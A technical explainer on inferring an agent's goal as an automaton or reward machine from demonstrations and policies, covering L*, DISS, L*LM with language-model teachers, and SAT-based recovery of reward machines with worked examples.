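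Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DFA within any fixed power of the minimum size. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even when the data is a single long run with a verdict after every step. SAT solvers nevertheless handle small cases, such as the wet robot, well.

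### Learning from queries

A learner that can choose its own examples needs far fewer of them. Angluin's L∗ algorithm (1987) learns a DFA by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given sequence is a success. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or supplies a sequence that it gets wrong.

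L∗ keeps a set of sequences that lead to different nodes and a set of endings that tell them apart. For the robot, it goes as follows:

1. The empty sequence is a failure and "recharge" is a success, so there are at least two nodes. L∗ proposes "succeed on reaching the charger".
2. The teacher answers with the counterexample "water, recharge". L∗ adds the ending "recharge", which separates a wet robot from a dry one. It also makes a robot that has touched lava look like a wet one, since both fail if they recharge next.
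3. L∗ proposes three nodes, and the teacher answers with "lava, drying, recharge". The ending "drying, recharge" separates lava from water, and the next proposal is correct.

According to *DFA learning*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, L∗ needs at most m²(1 + k) + m log₂ ℓ membership queries for an automaton with m nodes and k labels, where ℓ is the length of the longest counterexample. For the robot, with counterexamples of up to 15 labels, L∗ needs at most 96 queries to find one automaton among 69 billion.

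The counterexamples are essential. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves that if the teacher answers a wrong proposal with only "no", no learner can always succeed in a polynomial number of queries. In the proof, the goal is a single secret sequence. With four labels, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of length ten, although an automaton with 12 nodes can recognize the secret one. Any practical number of tests can similarly miss a goal that depends on a rare combination of events.

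Researchers have also used L∗ on recurrent neural networks, with the network answering the queries. But an investigator who has only demonstrations has no teacher to query and no labels, so they can see the path the robot took but not whether it succeeded.

### Turning demonstrations into labeled examples

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues get around this by having the search conjecture the labels. Their method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), repeats four steps:

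1. A DFA learner proposes a small automaton that is consistent with the current labeled examples. At the start there are none.
2. A planner works out how an agent with that goal would act, using the causal entropy model.
3. DISS compares this with the demonstrations and chooses a path that the agent did not take, such that changing the path's label should make the demonstrations less surprising.
4. It adds the path with its new label to the examples and returns to the first step.

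The third step uses a prefix tree of the demonstrations, in which demonstrations share a path until they diverge. Some nodes are choices by the agent, and others are chance outcomes, such as whether the agent slips. Any path outside the demonstrations follows the tree up to some node, called its pivot, and then leaves it.

Each pivot k has a value Vₖ, which summarizes everything outside the tree at that point. For a choice by the agent, it is the soft maximum over the actions that nobody demonstrated. For a chance node, it is the average over the outcomes that did not occur. The soft Bellman equations compute the probability of every demonstrated action from these values alone. An automaton is discrete, so nobody can take the derivative of the surprise with respect to it, but the surprise does have a derivative with respect to each pivot value:

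∂(surprise)/∂Vₖ = Σ nᵢⱼ (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ).

The sum is over the demonstrated choices, each leading from a tree node i to a tree node j. Here nᵢⱼ is the number of demonstrations that include that choice, and pᵢₖ is the probability that the model agent, starting from i, leaves the tree at k.

If the derivative is positive, lowering Vₖ makes the demonstrations less surprising, so DISS takes a path that leaves at k and that the current automaton accepts, and marks it as a failure. If the derivative is negative, DISS takes a rejected path instead and marks it as a success.

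### One relabeling at the junction

The wet robot is at the junction again, with a rationality coefficient of 10, and the current candidate is the plain goal. As before, the model robot takes the detour 27% of the time, so the real robot's detour has a surprise of 1.31 nats.

The direct route leaves the tree at the junction. The model robot leaves there with probability 0.73, and a robot already on the detour can't leave there, so the derivative is 0.73 − 0 = 0.73. If a slip on the detour takes the robot off the demonstrated path 15% of the time, the derivative for that pivot is 0.27 × 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.11. The first derivative corresponds to making the detour look sensible by making the direct route worse, and the second to doing so by making the detour safer.

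DISS chooses a pivot at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the size of the derivative. In the experiments the exponent was 500 times that size, so here it would choose the junction practically every time. DISS then samples a path from the model robot's own policy, which will probably go straight to the charger, and marks "water, recharge" as a failure. If the next automaton rejects every direct route for a wet robot, the probability of the detour rises to 0.9998 and the surprise falls almost to zero. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report the same first step on their 8×8 grid. Under the plain goal, the largest derivative there is at the point where the robot leaves the water for the drying tile.

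The calculation can go wrong if two actions have the same effect. Suppose either of two equivalent actions could have made the robot's last move onto the charger. DISS may treat the unused action as a distinct alternative and mark its path as a failure, even though that path has the same labels as the demonstration. The proposed remedy is to treat all actions as equivalent at first and separate two of them only after some candidate goal gives them different values.

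### Energy and annealing

A conjectured label can be wrong, so DISS needs a way to judge the automata that result. It gives each one an energy,

energy(φ) = size(φ) + c · surprise(φ),

and treats e^(−energy) as proportional to the posterior probability. The experiments use c = 1. Size is the length of a binary description of the automaton, and most of that length goes to transitions that change the node. The robot's plain goal has two such transitions and its full goal has six, so the drying rule has to reduce the surprise by enough to pay for four more.

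The search uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a move to lower energy and accepts an increase of ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). The temperature T starts near 100 and falls to 1 over 100 iterations. Every ten iterations, the search returns to one of the best sets of examples found so far. Chou and colleagues' method also generates its own failures, but DISS can retract a label. This matters because DISS's early guesses depend on a poor model of the goal.

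The pseudocode in the DISS paper appears to have three sign errors, so the paper's text is the better guide for reimplementing the algorithm. As printed, the pseudocode favors the pivots with the smallest derivatives, accepts bad moves more often the worse they are, and resets to the highest energy.

### What the experiments found

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments on the 8×8 grid, where the robot has a 1/32 chance of being blown downward, using a planning horizon of 15 steps. In the monolithic experiment, DISS received two complete, unlabeled demonstrations and searched over all DFAs over the four labels. In one demonstration the robot goes directly to the charger, and in the other it slips into water, dries off and recharges. In the incremental experiment, DISS received only the wet path, cut off before the robot reached the charger, and considered only automata that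 already required recharging and avoiding lava.

The experiments compared DISS with two alternatives. One enumerated automata from smallest to largest, optionally including only those that accepted the demonstrations. The other was a version of DISS that chose pivots uniformly at random. It still used the sign of the derivative to decide which way to relabel a path, but ignored the derivative's size.

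DISS found more low-energy automata than both baselines in the same number of iterations, and the energies it reached were lower. In the incremental experiment, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Annealing can't have contributed much, because at iteration six the temperature is still 95 and the search accepts an energy increase of 10 with probability 90%. The speed came from the relabeling and the learner's preference for small automata. In the monolithic experiment, the energy dropped sharply at about iteration 15, when DISS found an automaton in which touching lava means permanent failure. Learning this rule takes many negative examples, because an automaton without it is smaller.

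| Experiment | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

DISS also ran faster than the baselines, but this is weak evidence that it searches better. Nearly all the run time went into planning for each new automaton, and DISS often returned to automata it had already scored. The baselines took longer partly because they examined more distinct automata.

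Both experiments used one grid and one true goal. The researchers deleted plain tiles from the label sequences and collapsed repeated labels, because the random-pivot baseline failed otherwise. This simplification rules out any goal that involves counting, such as staying in the water for two steps.

### Where the learned automata were wrong

In both experiments the best automaton contained the drying rule. The automata differed from the true one mainly in what they accepted after the robot had reached the charger. On this grid, a robot that has reached the charger has too few steps left to do anything else that matters, so automata that differ only after that point predict the same behavior, and many had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations. If two goals lead to nearly the same policy in an environment, only prior knowledge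 can distinguish them. For example, demonstrations on a map without lava can't reveal a rule about lava.

The choice of prior can therefore change which automaton the search returns. Lauffer and colleagues changed the DFA learner to look for several small automata that must all accept, instead of a single large one. On the robot task, DISS returned an incorrect automaton with the original learner and a correct combination with the new one. This is probably because the true goal is simpler to describe as separate automata. If the robot can continue after recharging, a single automaton for the full goal needs five nodes and 11 transitions that change the node, while separate automata for the lava, charging and drying rules need 1, 1 and 3 such transitions. A preference for short descriptions thus makes the true goal harder to find as a single automaton and easier to find as several. An agent's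 goal may not be a list of separate rules, but people often write goals that way.

### Answers from a language model

Demonstrations leave many histories unlabeled, and a written description of the task might help label some of them. *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) gives a large language model a description of the robot's task and uses the model as the teacher for membership queries. Each prompt contains the rules, the examples labeled so far, and a question such as whether "water, recharge" is a positive example. The model can reason at length, but a fixed grammar restricts its final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure". A cache stores every answer and every known example, so later answers can't contradict them.

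The "unsure" option came from reading the model's output. When the model could answer only yes or no, it often wrote that it was unsure and then made up an answer.

L∗LM can use either of two learners. One is L∗, with "unsure" answers treated as "no". The other uses a SAT solver to find the two smallest consistent automata, then queries a sequence that only one of them accepts. It skips the query if the answer is "unsure". DISS supplies further labels from the demonstrations and scores the result.

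A language model alone was a poor teacher. The researchers described seven simple rules for strings of zeros and ones, known as the Tomita grammars, to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and asked 30 questions about each rule. The error rate ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%, and every answer was wrong for two of the rules. According to the paper, letting the models answer "unsure" lowered the error rate by at most 10 percentage points, but its tables list the same number of wrong answers with and without that option. These models are old, and current ones would very likely make fewer mistakes on such short strings.

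On the robot task, with the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the researchers varied the learner, the description, the "unsure" option and the number of questions per iteration, from 0 to 32:

- With no questions, which leaves DISS on its own, the search never reached an energy as low as that of the true automaton. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right automaton.
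- Even with all three rules in the description, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations of DISS to find a good automaton. The description did not replace the demonstrations.
- Replacing the drying rule with the word "unknown" made little difference to the SAT-based learner, which could recover the rule from the demonstrations. It hurt L∗ considerably.
- The "unsure" option helped both learners, and L∗ most of all.
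- The SAT-based learner did as well as L∗ or better throughout. It asks only questions that separate the remaining small automata. L∗ asks many that hardly matter, and each one is another chance for a wrong answer.

The researchers also let models write a program to answer the queries. Those programs never helped the search find an adequate automaton.

Counting "unsure" as "no" put L∗ at a disadvantage. Several extensions of L∗ handle such answers, although the paper says that none is known. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) reviews earlier algorithms for teachers who may answer "don't care", and presents a faster one. The new algorithm finds the smallest DFA that agrees with every "yes" and "no". It solves almost all of a standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while an earlier L∗-based method solved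 about half. However, "don't care" means that either label is acceptable, whereas an "unsure" teacher doesn't know which label is right, so the smallest automaton may assign the wrong one.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

A better language model will apply a description more accurately, but it can't supply a missing one. For a trained agent, the nearest substitute is usually a statement of the training reward or the designers' intent, but the agent may have learned something else.

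Suppose the designers wanted a robot that avoids lava and recharges, but the robot also learned the drying rule. A language model given the designers' statement will label "water, recharge" as a success, although the demonstrations suggest it is a failure. In each iteration, the model can contribute up to 32 labels, while DISS contributes one.

The experiment with the missing rule is the closest test of this situation, but it was easier in two ways. The word "unknown" indicated that a rule was missing, and designers who don't know about a rule would not include that word. Drying off before touching a charger is also common sense, so a model might guess it. In an earlier version of the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) warned that a language model's common sense could be a "double-edged sword" when the rules are nuanced or counterintuitive.

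L∗LM limits the harm from a misleading description because an automaton's energy depends only on its size and the demonstrations. The language model's answers affect which automata the search considers, so a misleading description can make the search miss the right automaton, but it can't lower a wrong one's energy. An investigator can therefore run the search with and without the description and keep whichever automaton has the lower energy.

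### Queries answered by attempting the task

The environment can act as the teacher if it signals success. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L∗ this way. Each membership query is a sequence of subgoals, which a demonstrator carries out to see whether it completes the task. If it does, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of that sequence. The program adds the resulting automaton's current node to the state and uses the demonstrations to train a neural network that predicts rewards. If a policy based on those rewards succeeds too rarely, simulated runs provide a counterexample and L∗ continues.

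The hardest of the three test tasks was to fly over four types of region in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, where any deviation meant failure. On ten new maps, the method succeeded 96% of the time. The same reward learning succeeded 11% of the time with four flags that recorded which types of region had been visited, and 0.3% of the time with no memory. On the two easier tasks, the flags did nearly as well as the automaton.

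Memarian and colleagues attribute the flags' failure to the repeated region. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flags distinguish every stage of a correct run. When all four are on, the agent should return to region 0. A successful policy based on the flags therefore exists, but training did not find it.

The method recovers whatever goal the success signal rewards. If the agent was trained on that same signal, L∗ returns the training goal, even if the agent has learned to pursue a different one.

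## Recovering a reward machine from a policy

Most methods for learning reward machines use the rewards as data. An investigator who wants to know what goal a trained agent has acquired can see only its behavior, and so needs a different method.

### Learning from observed rewards

When the rewards are visible, the task is to find a machine that maps each recorded label sequence to the recorded rewards. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest such machine while the agent is still learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, look for a machine that splits a partly hidden task into subproblems that need no further memory. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) works from a fixed set of recorded runs, for cases where the learner cannot collect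 more. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, because in a task like mining, the pay for a delivery varies with ore purity and the market. Size is a common obstacle, and according to *FORM* (2025), learning quickly becomes infeasible as nodes or labels are added. An investigator who can still query the training reward can use these methods to recover the training goal, as L∗ does from a success signal, and compare it with the agent's behavior. If the machine learned from the wet robot's training rewards has no "wet" node but the robot's behavior requires one, the robot has learned a rule that its training reward does not contain.

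### What behavior reveals about a machine

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, recover a reward machine without seeing either its rewards or its nodes. They assume that the agent knows its current node u and follows the policy π(a | s, u) that maximizes

E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λH(π(· | sₜ, uₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice and λ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth. The investigator knows the states, the labeling function and the action probabilities, but not u. What they can observe is the history policy, defined here on sequences σ of event labels:

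π_h(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ_u*(u_I, σ)).

The expression δ_u*(u_I, σ) is the node that the machine reaches from its initial node after reading σ.

This function contains everything that behavior in the environment can reveal about the machine. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if they produce the same history policy, and observing behavior in that environment cannot distinguish them. Machines that give the same rewards on every label sequence are policy-equivalent, but some machines that give different rewards are too. The goal is therefore to find the smallest machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

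The evidence comes from distinguishing pairs, which are two histories that end in the same state but after which the agent acts differently. The two histories must have led to different nodes. Each state has exactly one label here, so both histories also end with the same label, which limits where an investigator can find pairs. In the wet robot example, no pair ends on a water tile, because the robot is wet there whatever happened before.

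### Turning pairs into constraints

Shehab and colleagues pass the pairs to a SAT solver, which DFA learners also use to color their trees. For a machine with n nodes, the variable bᵢₖⱼ is true if label k leads from node i to node j. For every node i and label k, exactly one of these n variables must be true, so each label leads from each node to exactly one next node.

For each label k, the variables form a matrix B(k) with bᵢₖⱼ in row i and column j. Let e₁ be the vector with a 1 in the position of the initial node and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the transpose of B(k) moves the 1 to the next node, so after a sequence σ of l labels its position is given by

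v(σ) = B(σₗ)ᵀ ⋯ B(σ₂)ᵀ B(σ₁)ᵀ e₁.

A distinguishing pair σ, σ′ then adds the constraint

v(σ) ∧ v(σ′) = 0,

where ∧ compares the vectors entry by entry. The constraint says that the two 1s are in different positions.

An optional constraint, called non-stuttering, requires that if label k leads to node j, repeating k leaves the machine in j. It suits tasks in which the time spent on a stage doesn't matter, and it lets the search discard pairs that differ only in repeated labels. It would be wrong for a goal such as staying in the water for two steps.

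The search starts with one node and adds nodes until the solver finds a solution. A single distinguishing pair rules out a one-node machine. The true machine satisfies all the constraints, so the search never needs more nodes than the true machine has. To find every solution of a given size, the program forbids each solution it finds and runs the solver again.

### The wet robot by hand

The wet robot's reward machine is small enough to recover without a solver. We assume there is no time limit and the robot can start on any tile. Recharging and lava end the episode, so only nodes u₀ (dry) and u₁ (wet) matter before then. With two nodes and three labels (*water*, *drying* and *other*), the transition table has six entries. Each entry can be either node, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables.

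Suppose a plain tile P has the drying tile to its north, water to its west and northwest, and another plain tile to its east, on the way to the charger. On P, a wet robot usually goes north and a dry one usually goes east, so its choice shows whether two histories left it in the same condition. Five pairs of histories that end on P identify the table.

| One history | The other history | What the pair establishes | Tables left |
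|---|---|---|---|
| *other* | *water, other* | *water* leads from u₀ to u₁, and *other* keeps the two nodes apart | 16 |
| *other, other* | *water, other* | *other* leaves each node where it is | 8 |
| *drying, other* | *water, other* | *drying* leaves u₀ in place | 4 |
| *other* | *water, water, other* | *water* leaves u₁ in place | 2 |
| *water, drying, other* | *water, other* | *drying* leads from u₁ to u₀ | 1 |

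The first pair removes three-quarters of the tables, because its two histories must reach P in different nodes. This requires *water* to move the machine out of u₀ and *other* to send the two nodes to different places. *Other* could still either keep the machine in its current node or swap the two nodes. If it swapped them, *other, other* and *water, other* would both end in u₀, but the second pair requires them to end in different nodes. Each remaining pair settles one entry.

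The result matches the automaton drawn at the start for these nodes and labels. The investigator did not have to suggest wetness as a memory variable, but can name u₁ "wet" afterward because water leads into it and drying leads out. The investigator did need to know which tiles carry which labels. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) removes this requirement by learning the key events from video together with the machine.

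### Fitting the payoffs

The transition table specifies what the agent remembers but not its rewards. Shehab and colleagues combine the table with the environment to form the product described earlier, with states (s, u). All histories that reach a given product state have the same action probabilities, so any of them can supply that state's probabilities. They then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find the rewards.

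With λ = 1, as in their experiments, the soft Bellman equations for discounted rewards give one equation for each state, node and action:

ln π(a | s, u) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [δ_r(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′)] − V(s, u).

The sum is over next states s′, and u′ is the node that follows u after the label L(s′). The left-hand side is known, and the unknown payoffs δ_r and values V are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so this is a system of linear equations.

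The solution is never unique. We can give each node u any number φ(u) and add γφ(u′) − φ(u) to the reward for every move from u to u′. The new values V(s, u) − φ(u) then solve the same equations with the same policy. For the wet robot with γ = 0.99, suppose φ is −1 for the wet node and 0 for the others. The new machine adds −0.99 to the reward when the robot gets wet, 0.01 for each further step it stays wet, and 1 when it dries off or when the episode ends while it is wet. The discounted total of these additions is zero on any run, so the robot behaves exactly as before. An investigator who read the second machine literally might conclude that the robot dislikes water, but its behavior shows only that it dries off before recharging.

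Recovering the transitions requires fewer assumptions than recovering the rewards. Shehab and colleagues point out that the search for a transition table uses neither the environment's transition probabilities nor the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It only requires that the behavior depend on history through some finite machine that reads the labels. Demonstration Informed Specification Search, by contrast, judges every candidate automaton by how an almost rational agent would pursue it. Under the weaker assumption, the search could still recover the right table from a robot that plans badly, even if the rewards fitted to its behavior were wrong. The drawback is that the table describes all the memory that affects the robot's behavior, including memory unrelated to its goal. For example, a habit of alternating between equally short routes would add a node if the routes produced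 different labels.

An investigator who already has a machine in mind can skip the search and fit only the unknown parts. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Zhou and Li (2022) let a designer draw a machine with symbols in place of some values. They then infer the most probable values from a few demonstrations, looking for ones that make the finished machine separate the expert's trajectories from others. For the wet robot, an investigator could draw all four nodes and leave blanks for the rewards for recharging dry and recharging wet and the penalty for lava. This can show how much a suspected rule matters to the agent, but it can't find nodes that the investigator left out.

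### How long the histories have to be

A label sequence can be any length, so there can be infinitely many distinguishing pairs. Shehab and colleagues prove that finitely many are enough. Suppose the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes. If the investigator knows the history policy for every label sequence of up to |S|u² labels, the search returns a machine policy-equivalent to the true one.

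The proof works by removing loops. Suppose the learned machine satisfies every pair up to that length but is wrong about a longer pair, σ and σ′. The agent acts differently after σ and σ′ in some state s, but the learned machine sends both to the same node.

When the environment, the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, each moment is described by a combination of an environment state and a node from each machine, so there are at most |S|u² combinations. A history with more than |S|u² steps must visit some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits gives a shorter history that the environment still allows and that ends in the same combination. Repeating this shortens both histories to at most |S|u² steps.

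Each shortened history ends in the same true node as the original, so the agent still acts differently in state s after one than after the other. Each also ends in the same learned node as the original, so the learned machine still sends both to one node. But the shortened histories form a distinguishing pair that the search has already taken into account, so the learned machine must send them to different nodes. This contradiction proves the theorem.

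The bound is far too large to use directly. In a patrol task with 16 states and four nodes, it is 16 × 4² = 256, and four labels can form about 10¹⁵⁴ sequences of that length. In practice, this task needed only sequences of up to six labels, of which there are at most 5,460. An investigator can tell when to stop by listing all the solutions. The true machine is always among them, so if the solutions differ only in the names of their nodes, they all represent the true machine. This check is valid only if the assumed limit on the number of nodes is correct.

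### Patrols and stacked blocks

In the patrol task, which Shehab and colleagues took from earlier work on reward machines, an agent moves around a 4×4 grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D. It occasionally slips onto a neighboring tile. It earns a reward of 1 each time it completes the circuit A, B, C, D and nothing otherwise. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible transition tables with four nodes and four labels.

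A second version has a hallway between the rooms, with its own label H. In a third task, a robot must move three colored blocks among three piles to produce three particular configurations in order. The table gives the results.

| Task | States | Longest history | Distinguishing pairs | SAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, non-stuttering | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, without that constraint | 16 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
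| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Stacking | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |

In each of these tasks, the search recovered the true transition table up to the names of the nodes. For the patrol task, it found six solutions, one for each of the 3! ways to name the three nodes other than the start. Assuming non-stuttering reduced the number of pairs by a factor of 23. This saved time mostly in writing the constraints, which took far longer than solving them.

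The hallway version has fewer states than the original but needs longer histories. The shortest sequence that reaches the last node is *A, B, C* in the original and *A, H, B, H, C* with the hallway. So the amount of behavior an investigator has to observe depends on the layout as well as the goal.

In these tests, the researchers wrote a reward machine themselves and tried to recover it from the exact action probabilities of an agent that followed it perfectly. The tests show that the search works when its assumptions hold. Even then, the answer isn't always unique. In a variant of the stacking task with a configuration to avoid, more than 1,000 four-node solutions fit the policy.

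### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

With only recorded behavior, an investigator has to estimate the action probabilities by counting. If the agent visits state s n times after history σ, the estimated probability of an action is the fraction of those n visits on which the agent took it. The estimates for two histories will almost never be exactly equal, even if both histories lead to the same node. Treating every pair of histories with different estimates as a distinguishing pair would therefore add many false constraints to the search.

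Small differences take many observations to confirm. Suppose the robot goes north with probability 0.5 after one history and 0.6 after another. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 390 visits to the same tile after each history to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As with trying many flags, some tests will also show a difference by chance. This will happen in about 50 of every 1,000 comparisons between histories that lead to the same node.

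A single false pair rules out the true machine, because that machine sends both histories to the same node and so violates the constraint. The search then has to find a different machine, often by adding nodes, and the result may wrongly imply that the agent has extra memory.

Shehab and colleagues use a stricter test. They measure the distance d between two estimated policies in a state by adding up the absolute differences in their action probabilities. They then set ε = d/2 and, for each history j with nⱼ visits, calculate

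δⱼ = (2^|A| − 2) · e^(−nⱼε²/2).

This is an upper bound on the probability that the estimate for history j is off by more than ε. The pair counts as distinguishing if δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ α, where the investigator chooses the threshold α. If visits are independent, a comparison between two identical policies then passes with probability at most α.

At the junction from earlier, the robot took the detour on 45 of 50 wet visits and 5 of 50 dry ones. The distance is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so ε = 0.8. With four actions, each δⱼ is 14e⁻¹⁶, and their sum is about 3 in a million, so the pair easily passes the test. If the observed detour rates were 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the pair would need about 1,270 visits after each history to pass, even at α = 0.05. A test this strict accepts fewer false pairs but misses many true ones.

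The stacking task shows how much data this can take. Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each, with α = 0.05. A thousand demonstrations left 24 solutions, and 5,000 left four (the true machine and one with a single wrong transition, each under two namings). A hundred thousand still left four, and only with a million did the true machine alone remain. Long histories rarely recur often enough for the test. With nine actions, it needs at least 20 visits to the same state after each of two histories to tell them apart, even if the agent never takes the same action after both.

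More data may not help if the agent seldom produces the histories that distinguish the candidate machines. In the stacking variant with a configuration to avoid, a million demonstrations left as many candidates as a thousand. One way to tell them apart was to compare the robot's choices in the first target configuration before and after it had passed through the bad one. But after the bad configuration the robot moved its blocks at random, so it rarely returned to the first target.

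Demonstration Informed Specification Search recovered the drying rule from far less data, but only by adding a preference for small automata and a model of how the agent plans. An investigator who can run a trained agent as often as they like may prefer to collect more data and make fewer assumptions.

### Tolerating false pairs

Since some false pairs will pass any practical test, Shehab and colleagues also replace the SAT problem with a weighted MAX-SAT problem. The machine must still have exactly one next node for each node and label, but it no longer has to satisfy every pair. The solver looks for the machine that satisfies as many pairs as possible, so it can violate a few false pairs to satisfy a larger number of true ones.

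The MAX-SAT version has no rule for when to stop adding nodes. The original search can stop at the first size that has a solution, but in the MAX-SAT version every size has one, since even a one-node machine is allowed to violate all the pairs. Adding nodes can only increase the number of satisfied pairs, and some of the newly satisfied ones may be false. The investigator therefore has to choose the size in advance or decide how many additional pairs would justify another node.

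Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm with two joints. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to move the arm to a colored target, then recorded a million runs in which the arm visited the blue, yellow and red targets in that order. They divided the arm's positions and speeds into 17.4 million states.

| Threshold α | Pairs accepted | Share false | Number false |
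|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 12 |

The ordinary SAT problem had no solution with these pairs. The MAX-SAT version returned two machines at every threshold, not counting renamed copies. It returned the same two when the researchers used the true machine to remove the false pairs, so those pairs did not affect the MAX-SAT result. The million runs were not enough to decide between the two machines.

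If the false pairs had come from chance alone, a threshold 100 times stricter should have removed nearly all of them. It removed just over half, so most of the rest probably had some other cause. A stricter threshold can't fix a systematic error, such as a recorded state that leaves out something the agent responds to.

The arm is closer to a trained agent than the grids are, because a neural network produced its movements. But the network did not have to remember which targets it had reached, because the researchers' program switched the target each time the arm reached one. The search therefore recovered memory held in that program. The experiment does not show whether the method can recover memory that a network has learned to keep.

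### Thirsty mice

Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to mice in the 127-location maze that Ke and colleagues studied with switching rewards. The data were 200 trajectories of 22 steps each from water-restricted mice. The researchers labeled the water port *water*, the home location *home*, and gave everywhere else a third label. With α = 0.001 and a limit of two nodes, the search returned a single machine. A machine with two nodes can store only one bit of information, such as whether the mouse has been to the water port since it was last at home.

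The search had only 4,400 steps of trajectory data, or about 35 per location before splitting by history. With four actions and this threshold, the test needs at least 21 visits to a location after each of the two histories, so it can compare histories only at the most visited locations.

The fitted rewards reproduced the mice's behavior poorly. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, mostly because the mice had never visited the location or tried the action. The reward equations use logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so the researchers raised every probability below 0.05 to 0.05. The policy implied by the fitted rewards was 2.66 away from the mice's estimated policy, only about 10% closer than choosing actions at random, which was 2.97 away. One of the three-node machines did slightly worse, at 2.71.

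The result is some evidence that the mice's choices depended on where they had been, but the fitted rewards do little to explain why. Rosenberg and colleagues, who recorded the mice for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, found that simple navigation rules drove much of their exploration, and that mice that were not deprived of water explored in the same way. A rule such as "alternate left and right turns" makes behavior depend on history even when no reward depends on it. The pair test would detect that dependence wherever it appeared in the labels, and the search would record it as another node of the goal.

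## Learning the event labels and choosing which histories to test

The list of event labels determines which events the goal can include, so a search over machines can only find how those events combine. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that this limits even rewards that need no memory. If an agent earns a reward in a particular state and no label marks that state, no reward machine can output the correct reward.

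### What happens when "water" is missing

Suppose the investigator's list for the wet robot leaves out *water*, so water tiles count as *other*. On tile P from the previous section, a wet robot usually goes north and a dry one usually goes east. Whether the robot reaches P from a water tile or a plain tile, its label sequence is now *other, other*. The search with known labels groups visits by label sequence, so it mixes these visits and the robot seems to choose between north and east at random. Robots that come straight from the drying tile are all dry, so their visits still look different. The search will therefore return a machine in which touching the drying tile changes the robot's behavior for no apparent reason.

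Comparing sequences of tiles instead of labels exposes the mistake. The two paths to P are a distinguishing pair, so they must end in different nodes. But their label sequences are identical, so every machine sends them to the same node, however many nodes it has. An investigator who knows the action probabilities can check a label list by looking for two tile histories that have identical labels but lead to different behavior in the same state. If such a pair exists, the list is incomplete.

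### Learning labels and transitions together

In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues do not need the list. Their program takes the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of states, plus upper limits on the number of nodes and labels. It keeps the true-or-false variables that encode the transitions from the known-label case, and adds a variable ℓ(p, s) that is true if state s has label p. The earlier conditions on transitions and distinguishing pairs still apply, and two new conditions require that each state has exactly one label and that state 1 has label 1.

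If B(p) is the transition matrix for label p, and there are m labels, the matrix for state s is

M(s) = (ℓ(1, s) ∧ B(1)ᵀ) ∨ … ∨ (ℓ(m, s) ∧ B(m)ᵀ).

Only one of the ℓ variables for s is true, so M(s) is the matrix of whichever label s has. A history τ of states s₁ to sₜ then leads to the node marked by

v(τ) = M(sₜ) ⋯ M(s₁) e₁,

and each distinguishing pair adds the constraint v(τ) ∧ v(τ′) = 0, as before. For the patrol task, learning the labels as well raises the number of candidates from 4.3 billion to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

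Each label learned this way represents one way of changing the node. With two nodes, a tile can keep the robot's current node, swap the two, always make the robot "wet" or always make it "dry". If a heater and a towel both dried the robot, they would share one label, and a tile that doesn't affect the robot's memory would share a label with the plain tiles. Shehab and colleagues note that the number of labels never has to exceed the number of states. If the limit on labels is higher than necessary, the solver can split the plain tiles between two labels with identical transitions, which the investigator should merge afterward.

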